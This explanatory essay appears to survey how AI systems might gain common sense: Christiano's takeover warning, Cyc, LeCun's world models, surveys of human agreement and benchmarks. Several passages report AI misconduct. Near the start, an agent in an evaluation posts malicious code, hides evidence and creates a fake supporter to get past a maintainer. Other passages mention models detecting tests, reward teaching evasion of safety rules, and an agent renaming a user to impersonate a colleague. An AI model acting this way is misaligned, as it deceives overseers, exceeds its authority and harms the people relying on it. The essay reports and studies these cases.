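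Paul Christiano gave a similar warning in November 2026, while delivering the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Barnett had once guessed that someone like him would have made better predictions than Yudkowsky about whether human supervisors could stay in control.

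Wells (2026) writes in *Driverless* that by a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things on Earth and nobody could stop them. Christiano put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. That is one expert's judgement rather than a calculation, though few people know the training methods better.

Christiano and Hinton's reason is that training rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping. This is the same problem as in the table, except that developers who use human feedback reward the rating, W, instead of a cruder proxy such as distance. An assistant that deletes the family's photographs and reports that everything important is safe may get the top rating from a mother who does not open the folder. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated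 Reasoning*, argues that reward can therefore teach a model to work around safety rules it appears to understand.

Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Field, an agent running on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the code. A fake supporter is useful only against someone who is likely to object, so the agent seems to have predicted the objection and used that prediction to get round it. But because people had set the task, the incident is better evidence that a model will pursue a task too far than that it has alien goals of its own.

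Tests may also miss such behaviour. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's observation that AI systems can realise they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. A model that did this could answer every question about the photographs correctly, and developers would still not know what it would do with the folder when nobody was checking.

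Christiano expects better graders to help. But according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks they will be enough only for the next few generations of models, and that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will work out the solution while they are rapidly becoming more capable. Bensinger had objected that programmers cannot ask a finished superintelligence how to build its first version. Christiano hopes developers can instead ask an unfinished one, which could work if they can tell its best advice from the advice most likely to please them.

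## The view that common sense needs explicit knowledge or a world model

Yudkowsky and Christiano worry about an AI that recognises a bad outcome and pursues it anyway. Other researchers doubt that a program trained mainly to predict text can reliably recognise bad outcomes, because it has learned how people write about the world rather than how the world works. To fix this, McCarthy's successors want to give machines explicit facts and rules for reasoning from them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, instead wants machines to have a world model, a component that predicts what will happen next and that they learn mostly by watching.

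### The frame problem and default reasoning

A program that reasons from stated facts must work out both what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes showed in 1969 how laborious it is to state what stays the same, a difficulty now called the frame problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example of a program with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. A red object starts in a house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Any child would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden, but the rules prove only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour.

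The obvious repair is to add rules, known as frame axioms, that state which properties each action leaves unchanged. One such rule would state that moving an object does not change its colour. With M actions and N properties, a programmer needs almost M × N of these rules. An assistant with 50 commands that keeps track of 200 properties of a computer would need nearly 10,000.

People seem to assume instead that things stay as they are unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this assumption because it is monotonic, which means that new information never removes an old conclusion:

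if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Γ′ ⊢ φ

Here Γ is what the program already has, Γ′ is any further information, φ is a conclusion, and ⊢ means "proves". Default reasoning gives up this property. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) also uses, is a bird named Tweety. In McCarthy's circumscription, "birds normally fly" becomes

Bird(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x) → Flies(x)

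and the program assumes that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow. It then reasons like this:

1. It receives the fact Bird(Tweety). Nothing suggests that Tweety is abnormal, so it concludes Flies(Tweety).
2. It receives the fact Penguin(Tweety), and it already has the rules Penguin(x) → Bird(x) and Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x).
3. It concludes ¬Flies(Tweety). Since a normal bird would fly, Tweety must be abnormal, and the earlier conclusion no longer follows.

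The rule about birds did not need to list penguins as an exception. Similarly, a program could assume that a large folder on the family's disk is safe to delete if nobody has opened it for years, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that the folder holds the only copies of the photographs.

With tools like this, logicians had more or less solved the narrow frame problem by the end of the 1990s. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Hubert Dreyfus were interested in a wider one. A robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard should update its record of where the cup is and can ignore the teapot, but if there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that updates only the facts named in its goal will lose track of the spoon, and an assistant that does the same will overlook the photographs.

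Dreyfus argued that specifying which facts are relevant in each context leads to an infinite regress, because the program must first recognise the context, which itself takes a judgement about what is relevant. Faster search does not help much either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to think of searching for them. Bar-Hillel raised the same objection to the advice taker, and default logic does not answer it. A machine need not solve the problem perfectly, since people overlook spoons too, but it still needs some way of deciding what to consider.

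### How Cyc stores and applies rules

In 1984, Douglas Lenat began the largest attempt to write common sense down. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of what his team entered: you have to be awake to eat, and each half of a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat pointed out that people hardly ever write such things, because saying them to an adult would be confusing or insulting.

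To find these unwritten facts, the team asked what the writers of ordinary sentences had taken for granted. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse entering a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". An employee would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for the most general version that is still normally true, such as "animals have heads".

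General rules saved the Cyc team a lot of work. Separate rules stating that a moose is not a mouse, and likewise distinguishing the rest of the 10,000 most common types of living thing from one another, would have numbered something like a hundred million. The team instead gave Cyc the biological classification of species and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

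Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc applies its rules with the example of a person who sees her daughter take her first step. Is she smiling? The situation does not mention her face, but Cyc can use six rules of thumb:

- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did it and what they did.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
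- It makes people happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

Each rule is stored as a logical formula. The first is

∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ Parent(x, y) → Loves(x, y))

which means that whenever a person x has a child y, x loves y. The program begins by supposing that the mother is *not* smiling. It combines the first two rules to get "people love their daughters", applies this to the mother, and continues for about half a dozen more steps until it contradicts its supposition. It can then print the whole chain as its explanation. Because the rules hold only by default, the result is a strong argument and not a proof.

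Cyc also assigns its rules to contexts. For example, the rule that you can see people's noses but not their hearts holds in most contexts, but not during heart surgery. When rules conflict, Cyc compares the arguments for and against a conclusion. Lenat's team tried attaching numerical probabilities to rules but stopped because dozens of people were making up numbers that nobody could justify.

A general theorem prover could in principle draw every conclusion from these formulas, but it was too slow to be useful. The team therefore wrote specialised reasoning programs, 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One stores chains of locations in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in a single step. Lenat reported in a footnote that more than a million consecutive queries to the general prover had timed out, and that the team had quietly switched it off about a decade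 earlier. McCarthy had hoped that users could improve a program mainly by telling it facts, but Cyc's developers also had to keep writing new ways to use those facts.

### What Cyc achieved and where it broke

Some of Cyc's early applications came close to common-sense judgement about outcomes. A prototype from the 1990s checked databases for absurdities, such as employees who had joined a company before they were born or who were their own emergency contacts. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which Cyc would find patients for clinical studies and list the reasons for each selection.

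Cyc did much worse on questions it had not been prepared for. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited the project in 1994 with a list of questions, most of which were far too hard for it. Finney (2001) summarises Pratt's report in *Re*, a message to a mailing list. Cyc had the fact that bread is food but could not conclude that bread is not a drink. It had information about the earth's atmosphere but did not have the fact that the sky is blue, and it had no link between hunger and starvation. Its ability to answer seemed to depend on whether somebody had typed in the particular fact. Finney also mentions a 1998 Pentagon test in which, according to the company, Cyc scored better than a dozen competitors combined. He thought the two results were compatible because the teams in the Pentagon test first received 300 pages of material to enter into their systems.

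The database later grew many times larger, so Pratt's examples are weak evidence about Cyc in 2023. But outsiders could not easily find out how much it had improved. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation in thirty years, and that it was unclear how much of Cyc dealt with common sense at all. Other researchers had found Cyc very hard to use, partly because it divided its knowledge into more than 20,000 contexts. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu (2025) estimates that the project took about 2,000 person-years and about $200 million to produce about 30 million assertions, and concludes that it failed.

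Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque, who worked for decades on representing knowledge in logic, think that more assertions would not have been enough. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) defines common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge from experience effectively to achieve ordinary practical goals. Someone who tells you to use a little common sense is not asking you to recite facts. They compare systems like Cyc to a calculator. A user chooses the question, presses a button marked "INFER", and gets a conclusion that doesn't affect what the calculator does next.

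Brachman and Levesque also suggest when a system should use common sense. People spend much of the day in routines, such as brushing their teeth or driving to work. When something unusual happens, they draw on past experience for a quick explanation or a sensible next step, and they think harder only if that fails. An assistant that is deleting temporary files is following a routine, and finding a 90-gigabyte folder of photographs should interrupt it. Brachman and Levesque do not explain how to build a system that notices when something should interrupt its routine. They call for research on how memory, attention, goals and reasoning should fit together, and on how such a system could take advice. These are sensible questions, but they also show how little researchers had settled after sixty years of work on common sense.

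### LeCun's world model

LeCun does not want people to write the facts down. Animals learn new skills after a few attempts, and LeCun attributes this to the models of the world they have built up by observing it. His proposed way of learning such a model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Slides by LeCun (2025) set out the main operations, which work as follows for a robot learning from video:

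1. The system takes an observation x, such as a video frame of wine in a tilted bottle above a glass, and a later observation y. It also records the action a that came between them, in this case tilting the bottle further.
2. A neural network known as an encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, its representation: s_x = Enc(x) and s_y = Enc(y).
3. Another network, the predictor, uses the first representation and the action to predict the second: p_y = Pred(s_x, a).
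4. Training adjusts the networks to bring p_y closer to s_y.

The system predicts a representation of the next frame, not its pixels. Nobody can predict every ripple on the wine, and a system that had to get each pixel right would waste computation on them. The encoder can leave out the ripples and keep the level of the wine. But if it gave every scene the same representation, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so the training method must also keep the representations informative.

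A model like this can reject a bad plan before anyone carries it out. In the design that LeCun (2023) presented, an "actor" proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and a "cost" module calculates how much discomfort they involve. LeCun (2026) describes the search as subject to safety guardrails, and says that the agents of his company, AMI Labs, work by planning in this way. In simplified form, the planner solves

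minimise C(s_n) over actions a_1, …, a_n, where s_t = Pred(s_(t−1), a_t) and every s_t satisfies the guardrails

C is low when the predicted final state, s_n, completes the task.

Davis and Marcus describe a robot waiter that might pick up a cracked glass or one with a dead cockroach in it. If the glass is cracked, a good world model predicts that wine will leak onto the tablecloth. A guardrail against spills then rules out the plan, and the search moves on to another glass, so nobody has to write a rule about cracked glasses.

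The cockroach case is harder because the model may correctly predict that the wine will rise and the insect will float, and a guardrail against spills will not block the plan. The planner will reject the plan only if its cost module or guardrails reflect the guest's disgust. A world model therefore helps most with judging what is plausible and predicting what an action will lead to. The judgement that an outcome is bad depends on the cost module, and building that module still requires solving value identification.

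Marcus and Davis have a different doubt about prediction as a route to common sense. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, an essay from around the end of 2024, they argue that physical simulation works well only with an accurate physical model and accurate information about the scene, and only for tasks that need quite precise predictions. Household problems often do not meet these conditions. They were criticising the kind of simulation used in video games, and LeCun's representations avoid some of the difficulty by leaving out detail. But their point that much of common sense is not prediction also applies to his approach. Watching video seems unlikely to teach a machine that a blurred picture of a dead grandfather matters more than a sharp one of a car park, whereas people have written about such things at length.

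### Why text prediction was supposed to fail

Researchers who favour explicit knowledge have long regarded word statistics as a substitute for understanding that fails on harder cases. In 2015, Davis and Marcus tested Google Translate on the word "working", which German translates differently for people and machines. It translated "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working" correctly, because each noun often occurs near the right verb in German. When they put more words between the noun and the verb, as in "The electrician who came to fix the telephone is working", it chose the verb for machines, so the German sentence said that the electrician was functioning properly.

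Lenat and Marcus made a similar argument about ChatGPT. Developers train language models to produce plausible text, which is often but not always correct. They got one answer from ChatGPT that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then another that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Cyc, by contrast, deduces conclusions from its stored rules and can show the source of each step.

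LeCun's explanation is that text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and doing. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022, he said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves too, but that no text explains this and even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. He has also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n words stays on course with probability

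(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, the chance of an answer without errors is 37% for 100 words and less than 1% for 500. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. The second assumption does not hold for a model that can correct its errors after rereading its work or running a program that fails.

### What became of the predictions

This view failed most clearly on pronouns. In 1995, Lenat noted that "they" means the police in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", but means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". He wrote that statistics could not resolve such cases. Davis and Marcus used a similar pair in 2015 and said that no purely linguistic clue was enough. By then, researchers had built a test from such sentences, the Winograd Schema Challenge, assuming that only a program with common sense could pass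 it. By about 2020, language models were doing so well on it that Leora Morgenstern, who had worked on the challenge, told Communications of the ACM that the assumption was wrong. She still denied that the models had common sense, but conceded that word statistics reflect some of the knowledge it requires.

Lenat's forecasts for his own approach were no more accurate. He expected hand-written knowledge to reach a critical mass in the mid-1990s, after which Cyc would learn much of the rest by reading. He also thought machine learning and language processing would probably never scale up without such a foundation, but both have since done so.

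Ordinary chatbots can now also say what happens to the object in LeCun's table example, which shows that a machine can learn such facts without LeCun's architecture. This does not refute his whole claim. Current models also learn from pictures and from running commands and seeing the results, so their success does not show how much text alone can teach.

Marcus and Davis acknowledged in their essay that newer models no longer made the particular mistakes they had found in GPT-3 in 2020, but they offered new examples. A model from 2024 had seemed to treat the earth as visible to an astronaut on the far side of the moon, and had confused the upswing of a pendulum with its downswing. They argued that developers can fix any one mistake but that new ones keep appearing. This is partly right, since people were still finding simple questions that models got wrong in 2026, such as whether to walk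 or drive to a car wash. However, if critics replace their examples whenever models improve, their argument can never be disproved. A fairer test would set the questions in advance and record how often models fail on them from year to year.

Marcus and Davis made one testable forecast, that AI agents would not work well until there was major progress on common sense, perhaps requiring a wholesale change of approach. They cited a test of 175 office tasks in which the best agent completed 24%. One agent could not find the colleague it needed on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to match. As of late 2026, agents built on language models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the forecast was wrong for that kind of work. Marcus and Davis could reply that agents still make mistakes like the renaming, and the loss of Davidov's photographs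 would support them, but an agent can make such mistakes and still be very useful.

None of this has changed either camp's basic position. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) repeats the charge that language models are brittle and says it has continued to prove true, but concedes that Cyc had a lukewarm reception. In his 2025 slides, LeCun still maintained that generative prediction works only for text and other data made of discrete units. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora seem to contradict him, but Marcus and Davis found that Sora's good-looking videos often got the physics wrong, which is roughly what LeCun would expect. His April 2026 slides still put a separate world model at the centre of the design.

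### Whether a text predictor has its own world model

Defenders of language models reply that predicting text well enough may require a model of the world. Suppose a father in a story copies his photographs to a blue drive on Monday, and his daughter erases the drive on Tuesday. On Wednesday somebody asks whether it is safe to delete the originals. The easiest way to predict a sensible answer across millions of stories like this may be to keep track of where the photographs are. A network that learns to do this has a small world model, even though nobody designed one and the network has never seen a drive.

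The critics suggest instead that the network has stored a huge number of overlapping patterns, which give the right answer when a case resembles something in the training data. Ordinary questions cannot easily distinguish this from a world model, because both accounts predict good answers. A more informative test would change one word, so that the daughter erases a *red* drive, and check whether the verdict flips, since the pictures are safe in only one version. Researchers could then lengthen the chain of events or use objects that rarely occur together. A model that tracks the situation should get worse slowly as the story grows, while one that relies on resemblance should fail abruptly when the story becomes strange.

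Researchers can also probe the network's internal state. They might find that it records whether a copy survives, but the network might not use that information. To test this with a causal intervention, they would change the recorded state from "copy" to "no copy" and check the model's answers. If the model then advised against deletion, and also said that the pictures could not be restored and that only one set remained, it would be using the same record for several predictions, as it should if it has a world model. If only the answer about deletion changed, the intervention would probably have altered a learned verbal pattern.

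LeCun's position needs a different comparison, because he could accept that language models have some world model and still say that it is poor and takes a lot of data to learn. He should expect a system trained on observation to need far less data than a language model and to do better in unfamiliar physical situations, such as those in tests that show video models impossible events. Lenat and Marcus could accept that a network has an excellent model of the family's disk and still be dissatisfied. They want a machine to show every step of its reasoning and the source of every fact it used, and the network might be unable to do that.

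## The view that there is no single common sense to learn

Barnett wanted a function that judges outcomes about as well as an average person, and Lenat's team typed in what they thought any adult knows. Both assumed that people largely agree about what is obvious. If people don't agree, a developer trying to give a machine common sense has no single standard to meet, and a model that seems sensible to one person will seem foolish to another.

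Almost anyone would object if an AI assistant deleted a family's photographs. But suppose the mother also asks it to clear her inbox, and it answers her aunt's long letter with "Thanks, got it!" Some families would find this efficient, while in others the aunt would be hurt for a long time. The assistant cannot work out which kind of family it is working for from general knowledge about letters.

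### How common common sense is

People often define common sense as what all sensible people know. *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, by the University of Pennsylvania research group CSSLab, points out that this definition is circular, because we call people sensible if they have common sense. Two of the group's researchers, Whiting and Watts (2024), avoided this problem in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* by asking people what they believed without first deciding who was sensible.

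Researchers gathered 4,407 short statements that somebody had presented as obvious or at least persuasive. They came from databases built for AI research, news media, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms and members of the public, and ranged from "A ball is round" to claims about abolishing the police. In September 2022, 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, each rated 50 statements chosen at random, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most people would. Each statement received about 23 ratings.

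Whiting and Watts combined the two answers into a score, which they call commonsensicality:

consensus: c = 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of raters who agree

awareness: a = the share of raters who correctly predict what the majority thinks

score: m = √(c × a)

Consensus is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they all agree or all disagree. A statement scores well only if people share a view of it and know that they do. For example, 22 people rated "Experience is imperative to run a country". Nineteen agreed, and 21 thought most others would:

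c = 2 × |19/22 − 0.5| = 0.73

a = 21/22 = 0.95

m = √(0.73 × 0.95) = 0.83

By contrast, only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". That gives the statement a consensus of 0.14, so it could not have scored above 0.38 even if everyone had correctly predicted the majority opinion.

The median statement scored about 70%. A statement gets that score if, for example, 80% of people agree with it and 82% predict the majority correctly, so typical agreement was far from universal but not low. Plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest. Liu's (2024) slides on the study, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, list technology, natural science and geography among the high-scoring subjects, and philosophy, social science and religion among the low-scoring ones. People also overestimated how many others shared their religious beliefs.

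CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* reports that these disagreements vary little with race or political leaning. People who were better at reading others' emotions tended to score higher. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton that each person's common sense may be "uniquely their own". If so, a developer could not solve the problem by building one model for conservatives and another for liberals. But the study's sample came almost entirely from one country, so it is weak evidence about differences between countries.

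Whiting and Watts also asked how much common sense a group shares. They looked for the largest fraction of people who hold the same beliefs about a given fraction of the claims. Nobody had rated all the claims, so they trained a statistical model to fill in the missing ratings and examined 50 claims. According to Liu, about 8% of people held the same beliefs about a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody did for half of them.

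Low agreement on a long list of claims is less of a problem than it sounds, because people can still agree fairly well about each claim. Suppose 80% of people give the majority answer to each claim, and their answers to different claims are independent. Then only roughly 5% of people (0.8¹³) would give the majority answer to all of 13 claims, about a quarter of 50. Agreement on the whole list matters to someone who wants to write down everything that everybody knows, as Lenat did, but an assistant deciding whether to delete one folder needs agreement only about that folder.

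### Language models take the same survey

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) put the same two questions to 35 language models because people often dispute the answers that benchmarks treat as correct. A model's consensus is how often it agrees with the human majority, and its awareness is how often it predicts that majority correctly. The researchers compared each model with each person on the 50 statements the person had rated.

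Twenty-five of the 35 models fell below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third. Some older and smaller models did surprisingly well, as these percentages from Nguyen and colleagues show:

| Model | Sides with the majority | Predicts the majority | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 79.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
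| GPT-5 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 48.5 | 44.5 | 46.5 |

These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding that models predict the acceptability of everyday behaviour better than nearly all individuals, because the tasks differ. Here, a model that rejects the aphorism about success loses as much as one that denies that balls are round, although 9 of the 21 human raters also rejected the aphorism. Models can also lose points by quibbling about things they know. In one sampled answer, GPT-4o would not agree that people open a window when they feel hot, because some might use a fan instead.

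The scores also depended heavily on the instructions. When Nguyen and colleagues told three models to answer as independent survey participants, GPT-4o's score rose from 75.2% to 81.3% and GPT-3.5's fell from 76.8% to 63.7%. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which model has more common sense. Developers have since released much stronger models than GPT-5, the most recent in the study, though a model's score had no clear relation to how much users liked it. For an assistant, the second column of figures matters more than the first, because an assistant needs to know what the mother would mind, whether or not it shares her view.

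A second test by Nguyen and colleagues had more worrying results. They treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population who would say yes, used it to calculate a score for each statement, and compared these scores with the human ones. Scores from two random halves of the human raters had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best models reached only about 0.43 with people, and GPT-4o reached 0.13. Many models gave nearly every answer with a probability close to 0 or 1, probably because post-training had rewarded them for settling on a single answer. Such a model may often predict the majority's view while giving little indication of which questions divide people.

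### Stankovic's doubt about the goal

In *Can (Should) We Incorporate Common Sense Into AI/ML Solutions?* (2026), Stankovic, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, asks why anyone should use computing time, memory and power to add common sense to a system if people cannot agree afterwards that the system has it. Stankovic cites research in which agreement was in the 80% range for facts about technology but near 50% where human behaviour and social norms mattered.

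On Whiting and Watts's formula, a statement scores 50% if about 65% of people agree with it and 83% correctly predict what the majority thinks. An even split scores zero, not 50%. If Stankovic's figures are scores of this kind, people lean the same way on social matters more often than he implies.

Stankovic also argues that the task may be intractable, meaning that the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A program that knows about gravity may conclude that a dropped object falls quickly to the ground, but it will be wrong if the person dropping it is in space or scuba diving, or if the object is a feather on a windy day. Culture, age, emotion and current events can also matter, and they interact. This is McCarthy's qualification problem with social facts added. But Stankovic assumes the exponential growth without proving it, and people manage well enough in the same world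 without checking every combination.

Stankovic does not want researchers to give up, and proposes "personalized common sense", which a system would learn from each user. He would combine this with methods that offer several plausible suggestions and withdraw them in light of new facts. An assistant for ambulance crews might suggest giving oxygen, starting a drip and having the patient stand up. The crew would see that the last suggestion was nonsense, so the common sense in this example still comes from them. Stankovic also concedes that a user's common sense can be mistaken, and leaves open when a system should override it.

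### Hadfield's alternative: reading the room

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, thinks developers are teaching AI systems the wrong thing. "Human values are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium," Hadfield says in an interview in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. An equilibrium here is a pattern of behaviour that lasts because people expect others to disapprove of the same things. It can change, as it did when countries began to require seatbelts. A model trained on a fixed set of labels continues to reflect the views of the people who supplied them, who in Delphi's case were a narrow group.

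Hadfield wants AI systems to learn the skill people use in a new workplace or on an unfamiliar bus. Passengers notice how others react when someone swears or nobody offers a pregnant woman a seat. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call this skill normative competence. It involves detecting that people are sanctioning someone, through mockery, criticism or exclusion for example, working out which behaviour they are sanctioning, and adjusting. If the aunt stops writing, a competent assistant would suspect that the cause was its curt reply rather than, say, the hour it was sent, and would take more trouble next time.

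The agent must also learn whose verdict counts. Hadfield and her co-authors use the term "classification institution" for whatever settles this in a group, which may be a court or simply the way people habitually react. In *Community Perspective*, Hadfield describes an experiment in which one group judged whether an outfit in a picture had short sleeves, and another judged whether it broke a rule against short sleeves. People were generally less willing to say that an outfit broke the rule than that it had short sleeves. A program that identified sleeves perfectly and applied the rule mechanically would therefore be stricter than the people it was meant to imitate.

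*Normative Modules* (2024) describes an early attempt to build the skill. An agent in a simulated community had to discover which institution the others treated as authoritative. When enough of them disobeyed an institution that had no authority, the agent learned to disobey it too.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), including Hadfield, ran a harder test. They gave a small language model, the newcomer, difficult exam questions, and it could improve its answers by debating with two other agents. These agents enforced a secret rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, they replied only "No response." The researchers used 48 such rules, which were arbitrary so that the newcomer could not have learned them in training.

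The newcomer could not learn the rules from memory of the last ten debates alone, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet. It did better when they added a component that studied the other agents' messages and edited the newcomer's replies to fit. But when they gave individual agents harmless quirks that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied those too. In one case, the real rule was to include a particular symbol, but the component concluded that every response also needed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

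Young children also copy pointless actions, but less often when copying means giving something up. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer to 200 words and introduced quirks that used many of them, such as opening with a sonnet. Most versions got worse at both the exam questions and the real rule instead of dropping the quirks. With the best editing model, Gemma 4 31B, both measures fell by more than half. The word limit may explain part of the drop, but it does not explain why the newcomer copied unenforced quirks in the earlier test.

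The experiment shows a real weakness in the second step, working out which behaviour led to the sanction. But it also removes the knowledge that would help a model most in ordinary life, because nobody has read anything about "velmish". In an office, a new employee who sees one colleague type in lower case will guess that it is a personal habit, and a language model might guess the same from what it has read about offices.

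Hadfield's approach also struggles with irreversible mistakes. If the aunt doesn't reply to a letter, an assistant can learn from her silence and write a better one. But if it learns that a family treasures its photographs from their reaction to losing them, it learns too late to prevent the loss. It would have to ask first or learn from other people's losses, which pre-training on human writing already allows. Hadfield suggests that models could consult another model or assemble "a little jury" when they are unsure.

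### Whether people agree about serious harm

Neighbours who disagree about thank-you letters may still agree that nobody should burn down a house. If people largely agree about serious harms, there is a shared standard for AI systems to learn for the judgements that matter most, and disagreement about manners is a smaller problem.

Whiting and Watts's data cannot directly show whether people agree more about serious harm than about etiquette, because none of their categories separates the two. In the breakdown by Nguyen and colleagues, the median score on human ratings was 78% for statements about how the world is and 68% for statements of values or norms, so people generally agreed less about norms. But the second category contains 3,191 statements, including political slogans and sayings about life, and a few dozen statements condemning cruelty could all have scored near 100% without moving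 the median. The survey of 90 societies in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* doesn't answer the question either, because it covers everyday behaviour.

Hadfield and her co-authors give an example that partly supports the objection. In the United States, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly, but it may not physically abuse children. Local rules vary within limits that the wider community enforces. However, a community can enforce a limit that some of its members reject, so the limit does not prove agreement. People who agree on a word can also disagree about which cases it covers. For example, parents who all condemn child abuse still argue about whether smacking counts.

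The objection is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by asking Whiting and Watts's two questions about outcomes of increasing severity, such as a curt reply, a lost photograph album and a death, and checking whether consensus rises. There is already better evidence for agreement on one part of the judgement about the photographs, that the deletion is permanent, because people agree most about physical facts of this kind.

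### One assistant for many communities

A company that sells the same assistant everywhere cannot rely on a single set of customs, even within one country. *Common to Whom?* (2026) covers everyday practices in different regions of India and reports that all the regions agreed on only 39.4% of the questions. Models answered between 13.4% and 20.9% correctly and tended to give the answers of central and northern India. This suggests that an assistant may apply Delhi's customs to a family in Chennai. The figures do not show that Indians disagree about most of common sense, because the questions concerned customs, which can be expected to vary.

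More local data would help. *Global PIQA* (2025) contains common-sense questions that more than 350 researchers wrote by hand in over 100 languages, and in one part more than half of the questions mention local foods, customs or traditions. But no collection will include the habits of one particular family, so the assistant also needs to know when to ask. It could act alone where nearly everyone would give the same verdict and ask where people are likely to differ. That requires a good estimate of how divided people are, and the models in Nguyen and colleagues' second test were bad at estimating this. Models that underestimate differences between societies will also ask too seldom.

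Asking does not help much if the assistant asks only one person. Stankovic gives the example of a traffic engineer who wants shorter delays and an environmental engineer who wants less pollution, both using the same system to run a city. The same problem can arise on a shared family computer. A father may see forty blurred pictures of a birthday party as clutter while his daughter wants to keep them all, and an assistant that had learned his common sense perfectly would delete them.

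## Whether benchmark scores show common sense

Benchmark designers look for questions on which they expect everyone to agree, such as whether a big object fits inside a small one. They cannot ask whether to delete forty blurred birthday pictures, because a father and his daughter might answer differently. Language models now get most of the agreed-upon questions right, but a model that does so might still miss a bad outcome. Whether its score shows common sense therefore depends on what the questions cover and whether models that answer them well also do well outside the test.

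### Five tests and an item from each

The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern published in 2012, consists of sentences like Lenat's about the police and the demonstrators. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A program that always picks the nearest noun will get one of the two versions wrong.

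Experts wrote fewer than 300 sentences for the Winograd Schema Challenge. WinoGrande (2019) has about 44,000, written by paid online workers. In one, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them had less time to get ready for school. The model must choose which one.

In HellaSwag (2019), a model picks the most likely of four continuations of an everyday scene. In one scene, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath. In the correct ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again, while in a wrong one she gets into a bathtub with it. A language model generated the wrong endings, and the designers kept those that fooled other models.

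Each question in Physical IQA (2020) gives a practical goal and two possible ways to reach it. In one example, the goal is to lift an egg yolk off the white with an empty water bottle. One option is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go, and the other is to press it against the yolk and keep pushing. The first is correct because letting go of the squeezed bottle creates suction.

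The questions in Social IQA (2019) are about what people want, feel and do. In one, Alex has spilled the food she just prepared all over the floor, and the possible answers are that she will want to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess.

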